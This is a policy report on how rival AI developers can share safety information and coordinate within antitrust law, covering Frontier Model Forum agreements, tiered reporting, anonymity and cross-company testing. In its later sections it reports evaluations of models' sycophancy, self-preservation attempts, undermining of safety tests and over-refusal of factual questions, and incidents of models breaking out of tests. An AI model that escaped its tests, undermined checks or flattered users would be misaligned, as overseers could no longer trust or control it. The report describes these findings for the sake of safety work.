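- **Registering joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the government can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, so a $50 million loss costs them $50 million instead of $150 million. MLCommons has filed such notices. The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so Felstead doubts that it would cover a joint pause.
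- **Asking the Justice Department first.** A company can request a "business review letter" on a plan. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead suggests that the last reply may be what puts AI companies off, since they would have drawn attention to themselves and learned nothing. Even a favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs.
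- **Reporting to the government.** In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordination on security flaws that AI discovers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company that reports a flaw to officials doesn't have to discuss it with its competitors, although the competitors then learn only what the officials pass on.

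### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI safety cooperation, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Google and a software trade association have made statements supporting the bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Its text is considerably broader than the narrow exemption for sharing information that news reports have described.

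The bill has two exemptions. The first lets companies exchange information and assistance on certain AI risks. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. The notice must describe the danger and the planned restriction, and the public wouldn't be able to see it. An earlier draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead quotes, had only the first exemption.

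Both exemptions cover a limited set of dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, dangerous self-improvement by AI, and theft or copying by hostile states. A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen would qualify, but one that produces insults generally wouldn't, so much of MLCommons' work on harmful chatbot answers would fall outside the bill.

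Companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. This would be fairly easy for a vulnerability report, but much harder for a joint delay. Slowing down saves money and lets the leading companies keep their lead, so a plaintiff could argue that the companies delayed for those reasons. The exemption is a defence in court, so it wouldn't stop anyone from suing, and lawyers would probably still sit in on the meetings.

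The bill's wording has changed in the companies' favour. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would have removed the protection if the Attorney General or the FTC decided that companies were acting in bad faith. Under the July bill, companies can lose the protection if they fail to prove their case, or if the Attorney General shows in court that their actions would probably increase the overall risk.

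Congress doesn't appear to have passed any version. *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (PolicySoup, 2026) lists the House companion bill as still in committee. In September, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said the legislation had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" an exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, which leaves some doubt about whether it was still included.

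The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before new members take their seats in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Do safety groups need an exemption?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems. He asked the US government to consider an exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law. Three days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He mentioned airlines as companies that have long cooperated on safety.

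Amodei and Lehane probably had different activities in mind. Amodei's essay was about the pace of development, and antitrust law treats agreements on pace most harshly. Lehane was talking about "safety matters", and airlines are known for sharing reports of accidents and near misses, not for agreeing to cut flights. If he meant shared tests, standards and incident reports, Felstead's analysis supports him. It also supports Amodei on a joint slowdown, since lawyers have warned, according to Infocom, that coordination between the big developers could count as restricting output.

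However, the talks may also cover pace, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed Amodei's call. Safety standards can also delay releases. For example, the three companies might agree that no developer will release a model until it passes a certain test. Even if they called this a safety standard, OpenAI might then need the waiver that Lehane didn't want. OpenAI could avoid the problem by getting Congress to require the test, since companies may all delay a release if the law requires it. Lehane did say that OpenAI would support bipartisan legislation on catastrophic risks.

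Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports the bill, arguing that it would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. The argument is most convincing for information exchange, which is probably legal already. An exemption for it would therefore do little harm to competition and might avoid a lot of legal review.

Exempting joint delays is harder to justify. If one company holds back a dangerous model and its competitors don't, the public is no safer and the cautious company loses money, so without an agreement perhaps nobody will wait. But outsiders would have trouble telling a delay for safety from one that protects profits. Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel is based on this problem, and the Trump administration apparently agrees with him. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*,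 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase suggests that it saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One worried that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas guidance is easier to change. Another was open to an exemption because, without clear limits, coordination might slowly spread. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts or say how many there were, so their arguments are useful, but they are weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think.

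A working group doesn't have to wait for Congress to settle this. Miller, a lawyer, argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A founder could start with test methods and vulnerability reports, and leave out release delays unless the law changes or the members get specific legal advice. Members who want to campaign for a legal limit on the pace of development can do so separately, so that a dispute about it doesn't endanger the rest of the work.

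### The usual precautions and what they cost

Lawyers have standard ways of reducing the legal risk when competitors meet. None of them makes an illegal agreement legal, and each has drawbacks for the group.

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A written scope | Meetings drifting into commercial subjects | Members may have to amend it before they can discuss a new danger |
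| A lawyer at meetings | Risky remarks going unchallenged | Fees, and specialists who speak less freely |
| An agenda that lawyers clear in advance | Surprises | Days or weeks of delay |
| A neutral convenor | Rivals handling each other's sensitive material | Salaries, and staff who can understand the material |
| No talk of prices or release plans | Exchanges that help companies to coordinate | Less warning of what is about to reach the public |
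| Minutes and regular reviews | Old restrictions outliving their purpose | Staff time, and records that a plaintiff can demand |

A written scope should link each restriction to the danger it addresses. PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* quotes advice to make this link from the start and keep checking it, because a restriction that was reasonable at first can become hard to defend. For example, members might agree not to publish a jailbreak until everyone has fixed it. That is easy to justify for 60 days, but after two years it looks more like an agreement to hide defects from customers.

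If six companies each send a lawyer to a two-hour monthly meeting, the meetings alone take 144 hours of legal time a year. A single lawyer working for the forum would need 24 hours. Companies could rely on the forum's lawyer for routine meetings and send their own for meetings about unreleased models or a new kind of exchange. They would still want their own lawyers to approve the scope, since the forum's lawyer doesn't represent them.

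Clearing agendas in advance works for a quarterly meeting about test methods, but not for warning rivals about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. For urgent warnings, the group can have lawyers approve a standard form ahead of time, with fields for the flaw, the affected systems and the fix, but not for customers or launch dates. An engineer can then fill it in and send it without asking anyone for approval.

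A neutral convenor helps only if its staff keep what they learn confidential. If they tell one company when another plans to release a model, a court may treat the convenor as the link in an agreement between the two. The staff therefore need rules about what they can pass on, and enough technical knowledge to recognise a commercial secret in a test result.

The ban on discussing release plans probably does the most harm to safety, because members would often like to know when a dangerous capability is about to become widely available. A company can usually describe the capability and the safeguards that worked without mentioning a date. But if it asks a competitor to test an unreleased model by Friday, the competitor can guess that the release is near. Members could instead have an outside laboratory run such tests and share the results after the release.

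## Protecting confidential information while sharing enough to be useful

A company may refuse to send a warning to its competitors even after its lawyers have cleared it. The warning may contain trade secrets, hint at what an unreleased model can do, expose the company to embarrassment or lawsuits, or be dangerous in the wrong hands. Each of these four reasons needs a different remedy, and a group that treats them all as one confidentiality problem will probably choose a remedy that doesn't work.

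Suppose an engineer tests her company's next model with her team's automated attack tool. The tool finds a jailbreak that gets the model to help with a dangerous biology experiment. She then discovers that the jailbreak has also worked for five weeks on the model customers use. In her first draft of a report, she describes the tool, which a competitor could copy. She gives the new model's score on a virology test, which could help competitors guess how capable the model is. She admits that the customer model has been vulnerable for five weeks, which would interest journalists and plaintiffs. She also includes the model's answer about the experiment, which might help someone make a weapon.

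Engineers at the other companies only need to know how the jailbreak works and how to block it. She can demonstrate it on a harmless request that models are trained to refuse, attach the filter that stops it, and leave out nearly everything else.

| Reason to hold back | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Sharing the result without the method, and limiting what readers may use it for | Removing the company's name, since competitors can still copy the method |
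| Hints about an unreleased model | Waiting for the release, or leaving out scores and dates | Secrecy towards outsiders, since the competitors are the readers |
| Embarrassment or liability | A neutral recipient, protection from penalties, and a ban on using reports in sales or publicity | Limits on technical use, since the harm comes from people knowing |
| Danger of the information itself | Fewer readers, less detail, and a fix before wider release | Anonymity, since an attack works whoever found it |

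### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the task of setting up an exchange of safety information. Its members signed an agreement to share it 20 months later, in March 2025. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-4 to its first reasoning models, so the companies developed a whole generation of AI systems before they had agreed to warn one another about the risks.

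According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff worked with the members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. They also practised on material that was already public. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. A new group could also start with briefings on members' published work. The company giving the briefing has already accepted the risks of publication, so the briefing adds little risk, and the group finds out whether the right people attend.

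The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

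Threats are probably easier to share than vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities, because the attacker is at fault and the warning reveals little about the company's own product. The members' warnings about copied models are threat reports. A report of a vulnerability can embarrass the company that submits it, and a report of a dangerous capability can also reveal how good its next model is. A group that counts its reports should therefore count each category separately, since a hundred reports about suspicious accounts would not show whether members admit their own failures.

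Members may use the information they receive only to make AI safer and more secure. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. For example, a company may turn a jailbreak reported by a competitor into training examples that teach its own model to refuse. It may not use the report to make its model better at chemistry, and advertising is not among the listed uses.

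Limiting how recipients may use shared information is the right way to protect trade secrets, though the limit would be hard to enforce. An engineer who has read about a competitor's method can't forget it when she returns to her other work, and the competitor can't inspect her company's training data. The limit probably works mainly by giving honest employees a clear rule and company lawyers a reason to approve the exchange.

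The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that under vague mandates, members receive a lot of information they can't use, while some important reports never reach the people who need them because nobody is responsible for receiving them. A narrow scope also lets the Forum bring together the teams that work on a particular danger. The drawback is that a new danger may fall outside all three categories, though "capabilities of concern" is broad enough to cover quite a lot.

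### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information in the categories above. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also says the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. Three months later the Forum wrote that the first year's exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

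The Forum hasn't published the agreement itself, how many reports members sent, which companies sent them or how long they took. Its account is consistent with six companies exchanging reports every week, or with a single company handing over its collection of jailbreaks to the others once. The Forum is also judging its own work, and it gives no example of a safeguard that changed because of a report.

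Reports can stay confidential even if their number is published. The auditors of Automated Indicator Sharing, the US threat-sharing service, publish yearly totals without revealing any company's weaknesses. The Forum could likewise publish three figures: the number of reports in each category, the number of members that sent at least one, and the median time between finding a problem and sharing it. If it announced that five of the six members had contributed, the sixth would know it was the one that hadn't, but the others wouldn't know which company it was.

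The exchange was at first open only to members of the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try it with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three announcements about the exchange, the latest being the May brief, and none names an outside company that has joined. Opening the exchange to developers such as xAI would give more models some protection, but every new company adds readers who might leak what is shared.

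### Three tiers for biological test results

The number of readers matters most when the information itself is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking a report in a given year, whether through malice or a stolen laptop. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with ten readers and about 45% with 20 readers at each of six companies. A group should therefore send a dangerous report only to people who can act on it.

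The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers for reporting on tests of whether AI models could help someone create a biological threat. The tiers depend on how much harm wider circulation of the information might do.

| Tier | Who should see the information | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations, and usually the models tested |
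| 2 | Trusted government agencies, researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Complete threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

Information about a vulnerability can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as the 12 months the Forum gives as an example. A company may also tell the trusted network that someone can exploit a model, without naming the model or the method. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish how testers enhance models, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier.

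The tiers are a sensible starting point, but they can mislead outsiders because the Forum lets companies move several kinds of information out of the public tier if the results are alarming. Suppose developers run ten tests and two find a serious weakness. If they publish the other eight in full and only a vague summary of the two, outsiders will underestimate the risk, even though each decision was reasonable by itself. The developers could reduce this problem by announcing every test before they run it, so that outsiders at least know how many results are missing.

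The Forum also gives conflicting advice on naming models. It recommends naming a model that is already public, even though this may raise the risk, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. Elsewhere it advises against publishing which model has an exploitable flaw if the flaw would significantly increase biological risk. A company whose public model has such a flaw could cite the Forum's advice to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

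Training data belongs in the private tier partly because it could help an attacker and partly because it is commercially valuable. An outsider can't tell which reason a company is relying on, and danger is a more respectable reason than commercial value. A group could ask members to state their reason each time they withhold something. If the reason is danger, a government biologist can check the claim without seeing the company's other secrets.

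It is also unclear how the tiers fit with the agreement the Forum announced ten days after publishing them. The examples of people who may learn of a specific vulnerability include the model's developer, its evaluators and national security agencies, but not competitors, while the agreement allows competitors to receive such reports. The natural reading seems to be that a company whose own model might have the same flaw counts as someone who needs to know, which would make the two compatible.

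A delay of 12 months suits an account of a past mistake, but it would make a warning useless. *Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (Wagner, Mahbub and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on exchanges between companies, cites estimates that information about an attack can lose all its value within days or even hours. AI jailbreaks may last longer, but the engineer in the earlier example should still send the filter at once and leave the full history for later.

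### Why removing a name does little in a group of six

A company that leaves its name off a report is only partly protected from embarrassment, because readers can still narrow down the source. In a group of six companies, readers at the other five can each rule out their own company, which leaves five possible sources. The report's content usually shortens the list further, because some members could not have encountered the fault. For example, only companies whose models accept speech could have found a fault involving spoken instructions in their own products. The table shows how often readers would guess correctly if all the remaining companies were equally likely to be the source.

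| Members that could have met the fault | Chance that another of them guesses the source | Chance that a different member guesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | – |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | – | 100% |

If only two members could have encountered the fault described in an anonymous report, the one that didn't file it knows the other did. These two probably sell the most similar products, so the report is least anonymous to the competitor whose opinion matters most.

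Readers may also be able to identify an AI developer that reports a jailbreak anonymously by trying the jailbreak on every competitor's public model. If it works on only one, that model's developer is probably the source. The developer can fix the flaw before reporting it, but that delays the warning, and older versions of the model may still be available to test.

A lasting pseudonym protects a member even less, because readers can combine clues from all of its reports. If the sender could be any of five companies and each report lets a reader rule out one more, four reports are enough to identify it.

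Anonymity offers more protection in larger groups, but members are still cautious about what they share. *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing* (2020) is based on interviews with heads of security at small companies who had tried a tool for sharing security information. All of them believed that anonymity would reduce the risk, but they wouldn't send details that might identify their company. Anonymity persuaded them to share something, though perhaps not the details that other companies most needed. Frontier developers have far fewer companies to hide among than these small companies did.

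Anonymity also creates a problem for readers. *Anonymity vs. Trust in Cyber-Security Collaboration* (Murdoch and Leaver, 2015) weighs the sender's wish to stay hidden against the reader's need to trust the sender. Murdoch founded Surevine, which built the online platform for the UK government's information-sharing partnership, according to techUK's *UK's CiSP delivering cyber resilience for a decade*.

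In its position paper *Countering the Cyber Threat through Trusted and Secure Cross-Domain Collaboration* (2015), Surevine argued that most organisations are unwilling to share anything that reveals a past weakness. They play down attacks in public, and this habit reduces what they share even in closed groups. Surevine therefore recommended removing identifying details when sharing information. It sold software that did this, so it had a commercial interest in the recommendation, but its description of the problem matches the interviews with small companies.

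An engineer who might spend a week rebuilding a filter because of an unsigned report will want to know whether its author is competent. Jisc's *Information sharing learning from social networks* (2016) describes the usual solution, in which a third party who knows the source vouches for it without revealing the name. This needs a well-funded information-sharing centre, which is one reason membership can be expensive. Jisc, a British non-profit that provides technology to universities, also reports a cheaper idea from social networks. Readers give public feedback on how useful each contribution was, so contributors can earn a reputation without giving their names, although in a group of six that reputation would soon identify them.

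A small group will probably do better if reports name their source and members follow strict rules about using them. Members could agree never to mention one another's reports to customers, journalists or investors. The secretariat could then publish general lessons without names, because outsiders have fewer clues about the source than members do.

Simple labels help as well. Surevine found that untrained people could use a traffic-light system, with green for information they could share freely, amber for restricted information, and red for information that only the company and the government could see. An AI group could use red for reports that only the company and the secretariat may see. It should label each report on arrival, since nobody can withdraw a report that 50 people have already read.

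### What members of information-sharing centres report

People need more than secrecy before they share information. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (2018) says trust must run both ways. The sender must believe that nobody will use the information against it in court, in the press or in an attack, and the recipient must believe that the information is sound. Both also want the others to contribute about as much as they do. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered companies some protection from liability and public disclosure. If the law has failed to increase sharing, the paper's explanation is that Congress neglected the other conditions.

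The most detailed evidence comes from *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed the closed user group of the Swiss national information-sharing centre. The group's 424 members were senior managers responsible for cybersecurity at banks, energy companies, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations. They joined voluntarily, after background checks, and decided for themselves what to share and with whom. Between October and December 2017, 262 of them (62%) replied.

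Mermoud and colleagues asked members how far they agreed that they often shared their own knowledge, documents and experience. The average score was 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the middle. Members also rated how often they commented on what others had shared, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "every time". The average was 2.34, where 2 meant less than 10% of the opportunities and 3 meant about 30%. So even in a centre with vetted members, most people usually read without replying.

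The researchers then tested which attitudes went with more sharing, using the 188 members who answered all the relevant questions. They allowed for age, education, industry and length of membership.

| What the member reported | Shares own information | Comments on others' information |
|---|---|---|
| Expects help from others in return | More | More |
| Finds sharing slow and laborious | Less | Less |
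| Thinks sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More |
| Expects pay, bonuses or job security in return | More | No clear link |
| Thinks colleagues' information is reliable and useful | More | No clear link |
| Expects a better reputation among members | No clear link | No clear link |

Only the expectation of help and the effort involved were linked to both kinds of sharing. Effort had the strongest link to commenting. This matters to founders because most measures that protect information also make sharing more laborious. An engineer who has to fill in a form, choose a label, wait for approval and log in to a separate system may be put off, even if each step is sensible. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 39% of respondents said slow, manual processes kept them from participating fully, and 24% said such processes stopped them from sharing at all.

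In the Swiss survey, members described their own behaviour at a single point in time, so the results can't show what caused what. Managers who share often may find it easy because they have had practice. Mermoud and colleagues also provide limited evidence about secrecy between competitors. Their measure of trust concerns whether colleagues' information is useful. They dropped a question about whether colleagues would take advantage of what members shared because the answers didn't fit well with the rest of the trust scale. Most members also ran different kinds of organisation, such as hospitals and power companies, which had little to fear from each other.

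The way the Swiss members shared information may be more useful to an AI group than the statistics. A member posted a short notice of a threat, and anyone interested replied with a brief comment. The two then met in person, perhaps over lunch, and the member with the information decided how much to reveal. An AI group could copy this by circulating a three-line notice and giving the details only to the companies that ask. Competitors would need to keep these meetings within the legal limits on what they may discuss, which would make them less informal.

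### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation shows how to get people to keep reporting their own mistakes for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

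The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, still operates, and has received about two million reports.

The process has four steps:

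1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report with a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone the sender to clear up anything they don't understand.
3. They remove the identifying details and return a dated slip to the sender as proof of the report.
4. NASA warns the responsible organisations about urgent hazards and adds many reports to a public database, without names.

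NASA knows who sent a report only for as long as it needs to check the story, which avoids much of the conflict between anonymity and trust. The slip gives people a personal reason to report. If the FAA later finds that the sender unintentionally broke a rule, it can record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. To qualify, the sender must have filed the report within ten days and have a clean record for the previous five years. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents aren't protected.

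An AI forum could copy most of NASA's reporting process, but not the protection from penalties, because only a regulator can promise not to punish. The forum would also struggle to keep reporters anonymous, since a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands of people who could have filed a report, while a frontier developer is one of six members. NASA's reports also come from individuals, who mostly describe their own mistakes, whereas an AI company's report may affect its share price.

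One possible adaptation would let individual engineers report near misses to the forum's staff. An engineer could stay anonymous among thousands of colleagues even if readers guessed her employer. Companies and their lawyers would probably object to employees sharing secrets outside the company without approval. They might accept it for an agreed list of minor faults, with the staff combining the reports into a yearly summary.

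### Warning rivals and reporting to the government

An AI company that warns its competitors may worry that a regulator will learn the same facts. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | While the incident is under way |
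| Between whom | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually from a company to an authority | The affected company and those helping it |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee the industry | To contain the damage and recover |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | Law, regulation or order | The company's own plans |

The Forum recommends that taking part in an information exchange should not by itself create a legal duty to report. Such a duty would give companies a good reason to share less. It also suggests keeping near misses and puzzling early signs in the voluntary exchange, because a regulator that received all of them might overlook the serious cases.

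This advice suits the Forum's members, who would presumably prefer fewer legal duties. A company might describe a serious incident as a learning opportunity and tell only its competitors. A group can guard against this with a rule that sharing a problem with the group neither creates a duty to tell the government nor satisfies an existing one. The company would still have to report any event that meets the legal threshold, even if every competitor already knows about it.

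The Forum also recommends deadlines for incident reports that leave time for thorough analysis, warning that regulators who expect a full explanation too quickly will get unreliable reports. The warning is fair for explanations, but a company can usually report that something has gone wrong long before it knows why. A rule could require a short notice within days and the analysis later, much like the short notice and longer conversation in the Swiss centre.

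### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. The terms addressed all four reasons for holding back, though the companies may not have thought of them that way.

The companies tested only models that were already public, so neither revealed what it would release next. Each used its own tests and didn't need to see how the other had built its models. Both risked embarrassment, but each knew that the other's report would appear on the same day as its own. They published general findings and selected examples, so readers learned about weaknesses without getting detailed instructions for exploiting them.

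*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company could test with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Such safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers. With them off, testers can see how the model itself behaves, but the results may exaggerate the danger to the public.

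Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models for Anthropic. They examined the models' willingness to help with misuse, attempts to preserve themselves, ability to undermine safety tests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Almost all the models from both companies were sycophantic to some degree.

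OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did less well against some jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded that both companies' reasoning models resisted jailbreaks fairly well, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

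These were useful criticisms, and each company published some findings favorable to its competitor. But the results came late because the companies tested only public models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports appeared, and it noted in its own report that the new model had improved in areas such as sycophancy. To catch faults before customers encounter them, the companies would have to test unreleased models.

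The trust between Anthropic and OpenAI was narrow. In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarking. The companies could keep cooperating on safety partly because they could separate it from their other dealings. The Forum's list of permitted uses is meant to create the same kind of separation.

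One successful exchange does not establish a regular practice. News reports in September 2026 described plans for a second round, but as of December neither company appears to have published new results or confirmed that the tests took place. Since the first round took a few months from agreement to publication, results from a second could still appear in early 2027.

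## Finding the staff time and the money

A second round of cross-testing would need the same people at OpenAI and Anthropic who test their companies' models before release. Most joint safety work competes for the time of such specialists, who also have to help whenever something goes wrong. A company can pay a forum's fee out of its budget, but it can't quickly hire another person who knows both the subject and the company's unreleased models.

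Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes in unusual detail how a developer reassigned its staff. In early April Anthropic began a company-wide push to harden its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

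Anthropic began this push because its new Mythos model would attract stronger attackers and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. The push started almost four months before Anthropic reported the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during badly configured tests, so it doesn't appear to have been a response to them.

The incidents then created more work. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, built a tool to catch models trying to escape from tests, searched old test records for escapes and wrote rules for outside testers. Anyone who could do this work would also be useful in a working group on incident response. Anthropic started its investigation because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, so specialists at both companies were probably busy at the same time.

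None of this shows that a working group lost a delegate. Anthropic didn't mention its work in forums, and a product engineer is an unlikely delegate to a biosafety group. The April push may have helped such groups a little, because it gave more people at Anthropic experience with security work.

Anthropic's account of its training is better evidence that money doesn't remove the staff shortage. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, and faults accumulated. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. A company that is short of people to check its own training is unlikely to lend them freely to working groups.

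### What six groups cost a company

If a developer sends two delegates to each of six groups that meet every fortnight, and each delegate spends four hours per meeting, including preparation, the work takes 6 × 26 × 2 × 4 = 1,248 hours a year. That is about 0.7 of a full-time post of 1,800 hours.

A large company can afford 0.7 of a post, but it matters a lot who does the work. If 12 different people share it, each gives up four hours a fortnight, or 5% of their time. If the same two people sit on all six groups, each gives up 24 hours a fortnight, or 30%, which their managers will notice, especially just before a release.

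These figures apply to a very active member. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety group met "bi-monthly", which can mean twice a month or once every two months. If all six groups met every two months, the total would be only 288 hours.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours a year | Share of a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fortnightly groups | 6 × 26 × 2 × 4 | 1,248 | 0.7 |
| Merge them into four | 4 × 26 × 2 × 4 | 832 | 0.5 |
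| Keep six, but let a secretariat write the drafts | 6 × 26 × 2 × 2.5 | 780 | 0.4 |
| Keep six, but meet monthly | 6 × 12 × 2 × 4 | 576 | 0.3 |
| Merge into four and let a secretariat write the drafts | 4 × 26 × 2 × 2.5 | 520 | 0.3 |

Merging groups saves time only if the combined meetings stay short and the same people can cover both subjects. A group on both biology and cyberattacks would need two kinds of specialist, and each would sit through the other's half of the agenda. It makes more sense to merge two groups that are writing similar guidance on testing. That may be difficult if they belong to different forums, because the members and the confidentiality terms will differ.

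The drafting figures are based on the assumption that a secretariat can save each delegate an hour and a half per meeting. That is 468 hours a year for one company and 2,808 for six, or about 1.6 full-time posts. If one full-time writer can do the same work, the members free up 1.6 posts' worth of their scarcest staff for one salary. The delegates still have to read the drafts carefully, or the group will publish the secretariat's opinions instead of its members'.

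### What the Forum's money buys

The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report*.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development (probably fundraising) | 3% | 4% |

If the Forum spent all its revenue, its programme spending rose from $1.1 million to about $1.8 million, while administration rose from about $0.8 million to just over $1 million, or 35% of the total. A donor might find that share high, though a small organisation needs accounts and legal advice however little else it does, and some of the work of bringing members together may count as administration.

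Revenue of $3 million works out to an average fee of $500,000 for each of the six members. If a specialist costs an employer $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, 0.7 of a post costs $350,000. So the fee and the staff time may cost a company roughly the same, and neither is a large expense for it. The fee is easier to find than the staff time because paying it doesn't delay a release.

Higher fees would still help. If each member paid twice as much, the Forum could hire ten more people at $300,000 each to take over most of the drafting, scheduling and follow-up. Members' engineers would still have to tell the group what they found last week, because only they know.

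### When a company can pay instead of taking part

Rival developers can jointly pay for independent safety research, as they have through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the fund in October 2023. Its size is given as $12 million in the Forum's annual report and "$10 million+" on the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

| Round | Recipients | Amount | Subjects |
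|---|---|---|---|
| First, from April 2024 | 12 | $4 million | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, synthetic content |

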